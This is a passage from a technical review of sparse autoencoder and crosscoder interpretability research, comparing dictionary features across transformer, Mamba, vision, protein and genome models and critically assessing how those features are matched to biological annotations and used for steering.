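They saw the same delay in a second task, in which the model has to work out who receives an object. For example, if Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to the third friend, Lucas, the model has to end the sentence with "Lucas". *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had already independently found the delay on this task in a larger, 370-million-parameter Mamba. Layer 39 of 48 was essential, and its convolution shifted each name forward by one position before the state received it. For names made of several tokens, the trace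 appeared after the first token. Neither group knows why the delay develops.

The delay can mislead anyone interpreting the recurrent state. A dictionary of single writes, such as Young's, might contain an atom that is active just after each name. Someone who labelled it by the token at that position would find a mix of verbs and commas. Matching atoms by activity would fail for the same reason. If a transformer atom responds to "Lucas" and a state atom responds one token later, their correlation could be near zero although both represent the name. Researchers comparing states with residual streams should therefore also try shifting one set of activations by a token.

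The similarity between the circuits is qualitative and so far covers two tasks. It also does not imply that the models learn the same features, since two models can follow the same steps using different ones.

### Dictionaries trained on several networks at once

Another approach trains one dictionary for several models from the start. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* for three vision networks: DINOv2; SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions; and a vision transformer trained to name the object in a photograph. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share a list of 6,144 atoms. At each training step, the method picks one network at random, encodes its activations, and uses the resulting code to reconstruct the activations of all three.

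More than 1,000 atoms were active about equally often in all three networks. Thasarathan and colleagues measured this evenness with an entropy that is 1 when an atom is equally active in all three and 0 when it is active in only one. A second group of atoms had an entropy of about 0.6. An atom equally active in two networks and never active in the third would have an entropy of $\ln 2/\ln 3\approx 0.63$, so this group probably consists mainly of atoms shared by two networks.

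Atoms that the three networks use equally can still be active on different image patches. When an atom was active on a patch for DINOv2, it was also active on that patch for both other networks only 27% of the time on average. The figure was 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the third network. Among the hundred or so atoms that contributed most to reconstruction, the figure was 50% to 80%.

The training objective encourages this agreement, because a code computed from one network has to reconstruct the other two networks' activations. To see whether the shared atoms exist without joint training, the researchers trained an ordinary SAE on each network. Between 23% and 38% of the joint atoms matched an atom in these SAEs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, while no random directions did. The rest may be artefacts of joint training, or they may lack a match because dictionaries usually vary across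 seeds. Training each separate SAE twice with different seeds would have shown how much mismatch to expect from seed variation alone.

Many of the atoms that only DINOv2 used responded to geometry, such as lines converging towards a vanishing point, tilted views, or the top faces of boxes. DINOv2's training on different views of the same image could well encourage such features. All three networks are transformers, so these differences must come from the training objective or the images.

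Researchers have applied joint dictionaries, called crosscoders, to language models, but the architectures they compare are often more alike than the papers' titles suggest. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), for example, compares Llama with Qwen3, both transformers. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares an ordinary transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, both trained on the same billion tokens. The joint dictionary had 18,940 atoms shared by both models, 3,226 specific to the ordinary transformer, and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model.

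In this count, an atom is shared if its direction vector in one model is at least 60% as long as in the other. The two vectors can point in unrelated directions, and in a first version many did. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the method overestimates sharing, but low cosine similarity is weak evidence against sharing because separately trained models can represent the same feature in different directions. Their final version forces some atoms to have the same direction in both models. The counts therefore depend heavily on the dictionary's design.

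### A convolutional network and a transformer

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compared networks that differ more clearly in architecture. ResNet-50 is convolutional and ViT-S is a transformer, and both were trained to classify objects in ImageNet photographs. For each object class, the researchers cut images into patches and fitted a dictionary of 10 concepts to each network. They then trained a sparse linear model to predict the strength of one network's concepts from the other network's activations.

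They first tested the method on a case with a known answer. They trained one network to associate a pink square with a type of duck, and another to ignore pink squares. The second network's activations could not predict the first network's concept for the square at all, though some other concepts matched well.

Most predictions of concept strength between ResNet-50 and ViT-S correlated with the true strengths at more than 0.6. A few concepts that mattered for a network's decisions matched poorly. For barbells, for example, ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting weights. The prediction of its strength from ViT-S was too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people near gym equipment, which suggests that ViT-S has no such concept.

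This is a weaker kind of agreement than Wang and colleagues measured. A linear model that combines many activations can predict a concept even if the other network has no single atom for it, so the result is evidence that concepts can be read out linearly, but not that activations are sparse sums of atoms. With 10 concepts per class, it does not test superposition either. The researchers varied the random seed only for a smaller network, ResNet-18, so they have no baseline equivalent to Wang and colleagues' second Pythia. The barbell concept might also be missing from another ResNet-50.

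### Do representations converge?

The Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) predicts this kind of agreement. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks become more alike as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text, because they all model the same world. Their evidence comes from comparing whole activations rather than dictionary features.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that network size alone can raise the usual similarity scores. Wider networks have more dimensions in which unrelated activations can line up by chance. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the score when researchers report only the best-matching pair, as they often do. The paper corrects for both effects by shuffling which inputs correspond and again selecting the best-matching pair.

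After this correction, measures that compare the similarities among all inputs at once no longer grew much with size. Measures of local neighbourhoods, which count how many of the inputs nearest to a given input in one network are also nearest to it in the other, still showed agreement. The networks agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on the distances to them. With $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, unrelated networks share a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours on average, or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs. This fraction does not depend on the networks' width, which makes the neighbourhood measure more trustworthy.

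The dispute remains open because larger networks may still be converging globally. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a similarity score for taking the maximum over layers can itself remove the growth in global similarity.

Two networks could share neighbourhoods without sharing a dictionary. For example, they could agree on which years are nearest to 1989 even if one places the years along a straight line and the other along a curve. The hypothesis also concerns what happens as models grow, so a high score for two models of about 150 million parameters shows similarity but not convergence.

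### What could explain the agreement

Pythia and Mamba share their training text, tokens and objective, any of which could produce matching atoms. The atoms may also match because any good model of language needs certain features, whatever text it learns from and however it learns. Existing comparisons cannot separate these explanations because they change only the architecture.

The effect of shared tokens is the easiest to test, and needs no new language models. For each atom, one can subtract its average activity on the current token before computing correlations:

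$$r_i(t)=z_i(t)-\bar z_i(\text{token at }t)$$

An atom's remainder is its response to a token minus its average response to that token. An atom that always responds to "in" with strength 1 has a remainder of zero everywhere and is excluded from the comparison. If an atom instead responds with strength 1 to "in" before a place and 0 before a date, and the two uses are equally common, its remainder is 0.5 before places and −0.5 before dates. A high correlation between remainders would show that both models use context in the same way. Matching trained Pythia to an untrained Mamba would be a second check, since any agreement must come from the input.

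Researchers would have to train new models to separate the effects of data and architecture. They could train a transformer and a Mamba on each of two collections of text, such as computer code and novels, with the same tokens and several seeds. They would then run all the models on the same third text and match their atoms by the remainders. If a transformer and a Mamba trained on novels matched better than two transformers trained on different collections, data would matter more than architecture. If all the pairs matched almost as well as two seeds of one model, that would be evidence of real convergence.

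Researchers would need additional models that fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one to test the effect of the training objective. The DINOv2 results suggest that the objective could matter a good deal, but those networks also differed in their training images. With language models, researchers could train the same architecture on the same text under both objectives, which would remove that ambiguity.

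## Do the features match known biology in protein and genome models?

Two networks can learn the same atom even if it corresponds to nothing outside them. In biology, atoms can also be checked against existing records. Curators have spent decades recording which parts of a protein bind metals, cut other proteins or cross a membrane, mostly without reference to any neural network. An atom that is active on exactly those parts passes a stricter test than one that looks coherent to a reader.

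### Scoring an atom against a label

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues. A domain is a stretch of the chain that folds as a unit and recurs in many proteins. Suppose a database marks ten copies of a domain, each 100 residues long. An atom is active on two residues in each of eight copies, and on four residues elsewhere.

The atom's precision $P$ is 16 of 20 active residues, or 0.8. Its recall $R$ is 16 of 1,000 labelled residues, or 0.016. The F1 score combines them:

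$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This gives about 0.03, although the atom detects eight of the ten copies of the domain. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) therefore computes precision per residue but recall per domain, which raises the atom's recall and F1 score to 0.8. In one real case, an atom was active on two positions in every tyrosine recombinase tested (a type of enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA). Computing recall per domain raised it from 0.011 to 1.

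The adjusted score can be high by chance for very common labels. An atom that activates on random residues, but often enough to touch every domain, has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of residues with the label. Its F1 score exceeds 0.5 if the label covers more than a third of all residues. Few biological labels are that common, and a comparison with an untrained network can show whether such chance matches occur.

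### Atoms, neurons and shuffled weights in ESM-2

Simon and Zou used the smallest ESM-2, with 8 million parameters and 320 numbers per residue in each of its six layers. They trained SAEs with 10,240 atoms and an L1 penalty, and compared the atoms with 433 labels from Swiss-Prot, a database that experts curate by hand. An atom matched a label if its F1 score was above 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and again on 25,000 others. As a control, they shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. The table gives the highest count in any layer.

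| Units tested | Units per layer | Units that match a label | Labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| SAE atoms | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| SAE atoms, shuffled weights | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

The last row excludes labels for single amino acids. The dictionary for the network with shuffled weights had hundreds of atoms for those labels, much like the single-token atoms that Heap and colleagues found in untrained language models. But it had none for binding sites, which depend on context. Context-dependent labels therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one, which readability scores for text often could not do.

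The comparison with neurons is less decisive. In the best layer, 25% of atoms and 14% of neurons match a label, so much of the difference in the second-to-last column comes from having 32 times as many atoms as neurons. A larger list also makes it more likely that each label will match something in it. Using 10,240 random directions in the trained network would have been a fairer baseline. The test also counts only high neuron values as detections, so it misses a neuron that marks a binding site with strongly negative values, as one channel in the Sokoban agent does for solved targets.

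Simon and Zou take the gap as strong evidence of superposition. But 143 concepts would fit at right angles in 320 dimensions, so the number of labels does not support this. The concepts could be spread across neurons because nothing makes the residual stream align with individual axes. The case for superposition depends on the 2,548 atoms being separate features. Some may be separate, since three atoms for protein kinases were active on different parts of the binding site. Others may be fragments of one feature that the SAE split.

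### What the labels leave out

Fewer than 20% of atoms across ESM-2's layers match a Swiss-Prot annotation. An unmatched atom may be noise or may represent something nobody has recorded. Some apparent errors are due to gaps in the database. For example, one atom is active on a single residue in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a group of enzymes. It was also active on a protein that has a Nudix box listed in another database, InterPro, but not in Swiss-Prot.

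In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) used labels that do not depend on a curator. They described the shape of the folded chain around each residue with 44 numbers, such as how sharply the chain bends and twists, plus some coarse information about the amino acids. For each dictionary atom in an SAE for the same small ESM-2, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where the atom is active.

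In layers 4 and 6, local geometry was significantly associated with more than 90% of atoms, but usually only weakly. Predictions of where an atom is active, based on local geometry, were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve. This is 1 for a perfect prediction and about 0.01 for a random one, since an atom is typically active on about 1% of residues. Between 82% and 95% of the associated atoms, depending on the layer, scored below 0.3. In layer 4, about 6% scored above 0.6.

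The significance test is also easy to pass because it shuffles an atom's active residues within each protein, which breaks up continuous stretches. The windows around neighbouring residues overlap almost completely, so a continuous stretch is more likely than scattered residues to match the geometry by chance. Sliding the whole pattern along the chain would keep the stretches intact and give a fairer null model. The scores do not have this problem, because Setlur and colleagues computed them on 10,000 other proteins.

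The geometric labels are most useful for separating atoms that share a database label. Four atoms matched the same InterPro domain, but in one protein each was active on a different part of it, such as the middle of a group of helices or the links between two groups. In layer 4, geometry could distinguish 78% of the atoms that shared a label. At least some of these atoms therefore represent different parts of a domain, which supports the view that they are separate features. One weakness is that the shapes come from AlphaFold, another neural network, although a small check used experimental structures.

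### Larger protein models

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the 8-million-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of ESM-2, using 476 Swiss-Prot labels and the same scoring rule. The table shows the number of labels matched by TopK SAEs with 20,480 atoms, 100 of them active at a time.

| Type of label | Labels tested | Matched, 8 million | Matched, 3 billion |
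|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 72 | 195 |
| Regions | 55 | 13 | 20 |
| Motifs | 37 | 3 | 5 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| All labels, including other types | 476 | 95 | 233 |

Matryoshka SAEs also matched 233 labels in the larger model, but only 72 in the smaller one. The dictionaries had the same number of atoms and the same sparsity, so model size clearly matters here. However, Simon and Zou matched 143 of 433 labels in the same small model with half as many atoms. They used a different SAE design, and for each layer they chose the one of 20 SAEs that best matched the labels. The label lists differ, so the counts are not strictly comparable, but training the small model's SAE differently could probably close part of the gap between 95 and 233.

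Almost 90% of the additional matches are domains. Matches to short motifs barely increased, and even the larger model's atoms matched only 5 of the 37 motifs. The larger model may therefore represent many more protein families without representing short functional patterns much better.

In May 2026, the Californian research organisation Biohub released ESMC (ESM Cambrian), a newer family of protein models, along with SAEs for it (Biohub, 2026). The main SAE decomposes the activations at layer 60 of the 6-billion-parameter model into 16,384 atoms, with 64 active per residue. GPT-5 wrote a description of every atom, which makes the dictionary easy to search. But these descriptions are a language model's interpretations, so comparing the atoms with Swiss-Prot annotations remains the more independent test.

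### Pairs of residues

Models that predict a protein's structure often keep a vector for every pair of residues as well as one for each residue. A protein with 300 residues has 90,000 pairs, and an ordinary SAE would produce a separate code for each of them. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) wanted one code per residue that could reconstruct both kinds of vector. They applied it to Boltz-2, which predicts how proteins fold and how small molecules bind to them.

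The encoder combines the residue's own vector with a summary of its role in all its pairs. If $h_i$ is the resulting code for residue $i$, the decoder rebuilds the vector for the pair $(i,j)$ as

$$\hat z_{ij}=A\,h_i+B\,h_j+b$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ hold the atoms' directions for the first and second member of a pair. This keeps the dictionary small, but it limits what the atoms can describe. For any four residues, the formula implies

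$$\hat z_{13}+\hat z_{24}=\hat z_{14}+\hat z_{23}$$

Suppose residue 1 touches 3 and residue 2 touches 4, but 1 does not touch 4 and 2 does not touch 3. If Boltz-2 represents each contact by adding a fixed vector to the pair's vector, the sum for pairs (1,3) and (2,4) should contain that fixed vector twice, and the sum for (1,4) and (2,3) should not contain it. PairSAE cannot reconstruct this difference. It can represent which residues tend to form contacts, but not which residues touch each other, and representing that is much of the reason for having pair vectors.

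PairSAE's atoms in Boltz-2 match many biological concepts. With recall counted by residue, they reached an F1 score of 0.5 on 29% of concepts at layer 33 and 24% at layer 64. With recall counted by whole protein complex, the shares were 53% and 50%. Neurons in a 650-million-parameter ESM-2 reached the same score on 0.8% of concepts by residue and 20% by complex. This comparison changes both the network and the method, so it doesn't show what PairSAE adds over an ordinary SAE trained on Boltz-2's residue vectors.

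Migliorini and colleagues also used 291 of the 16,384 dictionary atoms to predict Boltz-2's estimates of how tightly a molecule binds, and explained 53% of the variance. Many of the most influential dictionary atoms were active on the small molecules, for which few labels exist.

### Evo 2

Evo 2, the mostly convolutional genome model, was trained on up to 9.3 trillion bases of DNA, depending on its size. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on the 7-billion-parameter version, using the residual stream after layer 26, a convolutional layer. The SAE has 32,768 atoms for 4,096-dimensional activations, and an average of 64 atoms are active per base.

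They started from known genomic elements and searched for atoms that were more active inside them than outside. For the human genome, the search used the score

$$\sum_i f_i\,(4m_i-3)$$

where $f_i$ is the atom's weight at base $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 inside the element and 0 outside. Activity inside counts once and activity outside counts against the atom three times, so the score is positive only if more than three quarters of the atom's total activity lies inside.

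The search found atoms for many kinds of element:

- In the bacterium *E. coli*, atoms matched genes, the gaps between genes, and two kinds of RNA that help to build proteins. Others followed the helices and sheets in the proteins that the DNA encodes.
- In human DNA, atoms matched coding regions and introns, the stretches that cells cut out before making a protein. One atom marked the first base after an intron and another the last base before one.
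- Near the start of human genes, some atoms responded to short patterns that resemble the known binding sites of proteins that switch genes on or off.

Brixi and colleagues went beyond correlation in two cases. In one, they deleted single bases from human genes. Cells read coding DNA in groups of three bases, called the reading frame, so deleting one base changes every later group. In a separate SAE for animals, plants and other complex organisms, they found an atom that became active just after these deletions and responded less to milder mutations. They chose the atom using 100 genes and measured its behaviour on others. Because they changed the DNA themselves, this is good evidence that the atom depends on the reading frame.

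In the other case, one atom was active on prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in bacterial DNA. It was also active on CRISPR spacers, fragments of viral DNA that bacteria keep between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. When the researchers scrambled the spacers, the atom stayed active. They conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences. Since the scrambled spacers contain no viral DNA, the atom must be responding to the surrounding sequence at these positions.

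The exon and intron atoms also worked on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. This is a weak test of generalisation, because mammoth genes closely resemble those of other mammals.

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the prophage atom on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It scored the atom with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. In some genomes the atom was active almost only on prophages, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places.

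| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Evo 2's prophage atom | 0.636 |
| Neural network trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| geNomad, a specialised detection program | about 0.79 |

One atom thus performed nearly as well as a classifier that could use the whole activation. However, Brixi and colleagues had chosen that atom from 32,768 candidates using prophages that geNomad had labeled. The labels here are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 other regions that at least two models had flagged, and judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones.

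In tests on other genome models, classifiers distinguished viral from bacterial fragments with a score of 0.951 using Nucleotide Transformer's activations and 0.583 using those of an untrained version with random weights. For megaDNA, the scores were 0.910 and 0.260. Training clearly adds information, but a random network can preserve enough of DNA's composition to support a moderately good classifier. The same control would be worth running on Evo 2's dictionary.

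Some atoms match known biological elements, even though theory gives little reason to expect linear features in a model that chooses among only four bases. Both the architecture and the data differ from those of language models, so the result is evidence that the method can work without text or a pure transformer. The result covers only the elements that the researchers looked for, and it does not show what share of the 32,768 atoms match anything.

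### Concepts or family resemblance?

Proteins with a common ancestor often share both their function and much of their sequence. An atom that responds to a short string of amino acids found throughout one family will match the label for the family's function perfectly, even if that string has nothing to do with the function. Testing the atom on other proteins doesn't rule this out if they include relatives of the proteins used to find the match. Simon and Zou divided a random sample of Swiss-Prot proteins in half, so close relatives could end up in both halves.

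An atom labeled "zinc binding" that instead tracks membership in a protein family could still match a real feature of the network. Family membership is useful for a protein model to represent, and the assumptions of sparse dictionary learning don't specify which properties a network should represent. But the label could mislead readers, because the atom may not respond to zinc binding in a protein from another family.

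Setlur and colleagues reduced the problem by grouping proteins whose sequences were at least 30% identical and taking one from each group. More distant relatives can remain, because proteins may keep the same fold after most of their sequence has changed.

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of assigning microbial enzymes to 161 subclasses. The first is a linear classifier trained on the atoms active on each protein. The second searches for relatives with BLASTp, a standard program for finding similar sequences, and copies the subclass of the closest match in the training set.

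| Information used | Correct subclass |
|---|---|
| Short strings of three amino acids | 57.3% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% |
| Which atoms are most active | 78.9% |
| Which atoms are most active, and all their weights | 85.6% |

BLASTp found no match for 123 of the 974 test proteins, which counted as errors. It was right on about 92% of the other 851, so the atoms' advantage comes from proteins without an obvious relative. The classifier's top five predictions included the correct subclass for 62% of the 123 unmatched proteins. Hu and colleagues also group the results by similarity to the training set, but this breakdown is unreliable because the group accuracies are too low to average to the overall accuracy they report.

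In a harder test, they removed a whole subclass from training and had the classifier predict which of seven main classes its enzymes belonged to. It was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% using the strings of three amino acids. The classifier can therefore use some general information about chemistry even without the closest examples. However, enzymes in different subclasses can share an ancestor, so some of this accuracy may reflect ancestry instead. ESMC had also probably seen the removed enzymes in its own training.

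Counting how many atoms respond to cases of convergent evolution would be a more informative test than counting matches within protein families. For example, the digestive enzyme chymotrypsin and the bacterial enzyme subtilisin cut proteins with the same arrangement of three amino acids, but evolved it separately. Common ancestry could not explain an atom that is active on those three residues in both enzymes. Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* describes a map of 6.8 billion proteins, organised by similarity in ESMC's features, that is meant to help find cases of convergent evolution.

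### Would a linear probe do as well?

Finding the best atom for a label requires labeled data, and with that data one could train a linear probe on the raw activations instead of using a dictionary. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares probes on the raw activations of a 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 with probes on the codes of several SAEs at the same sparsity. The probes predict what proteins do, which processes they take part in and where in the cell they are found. The scores below are averages over these three tasks.

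| Method | Best F1-type score | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | 0.537 | 0.522 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.421 | 0.340 |
| Gated SAE | 0.441 | 0.368 |
| TopK SAE | 0.444 | 0.379 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 0.487 |

The ordinary SAEs lost a good deal of information that a linear probe could read from ESM-2's activations, so the loss is evidence against the dictionaries and not against linear readout. In language models, too, probes on raw activations tend to outperform probes on SAE features.

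ProtSAE does about as well as the probe because of its design. It reserves one atom for each label, trains a linear classifier to predict that label, and uses the classifier's rescaled weights in the atom's encoder. These atoms are therefore linear probes inside an SAE, and their accuracy is weak evidence of which features an unsupervised dictionary would find.

Hu and colleagues do not compare ESMC's atoms with a probe on the model's raw activations, so their results show that the atoms carry useful information but not that the dictionary was needed to get it. Unlike a probe, an unsupervised dictionary can suggest patterns for which no label exists. Those patterns need confirmation from laboratory work or another database, as InterPro provided for the missing Nudix label.

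### Steering protein models

Simon and Zou tested a pattern whose effect is easy to measure, the glycine at every third position in collagen. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden residue three places later, and strengthened atoms for this pattern at the visible glycine only. Each of the three atoms they tried raised the predicted probability of glycine at the hidden position. The effect also reached later repeats, more weakly each time. Three atoms for glycine in general changed the prediction only at the edited position, so it is unlikely that just any push towards glycine would have had the same effect.

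Parsan and colleagues steered ESMFold, which predicts a protein's structure from ESM-2's activations. To check that the SAE preserved enough information, they first compared ESMFold's predictions with the experimental structures of 17 test proteins. The average difference was 3.2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) with reconstructed activations and 2.9 with the original activations from the same layer. They then weakened a dictionary atom associated with water-repelling residues while ESMFold processed myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The surface exposed to water grew by 31.5%, and the backbone moved by 2.8 ångströms. The surface grew even when ESMFold still received the correct amino acid sequence. This test covered one dictionary atom in one protein, and Parsan and colleagues note that a linear probe or a smaller model might achieve the same.

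For each of seven functions, Liu and colleagues hid half of a protein's residues and had ESM-2 fill them in, with and without strengthening the atom for that function. Strengthening the atom made the predicted structures more similar to those of natural proteins with the function. One generated protein was similar in shape to a natural protein that represses genes, although their sequences were only 30% identical. A similar shape makes the function plausible, but only an experiment could confirm it. ProtSAE also uses labels to train these atoms, so the result does not show that ordinary SAEs could be steered this way.

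Setlur and colleagues removed atoms instead of strengthening them, and tested how this changed ESM-2's predictions of which residues are in contact. For one atom associated with contacts between distant parts of the chain, the predictions changed in proportion to how much of the atom they removed. In a larger test with 200 atoms and 947 proteins, many removals shifted the predicted contacts in the direction of the atom's geometric label by more than removing another, similarly sparse atom did.

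Most of these experiments measure the size of the effect for chosen atoms, so we still have no good estimate of how often a randomly chosen protein atom steers as its label predicts. There is less evidence for DNA. Goodfire worked on the Evo 2 dictionary with the Arc Institute, and its *Interpreting Evo 2* describes steering the model's output as promising but at an early stage.
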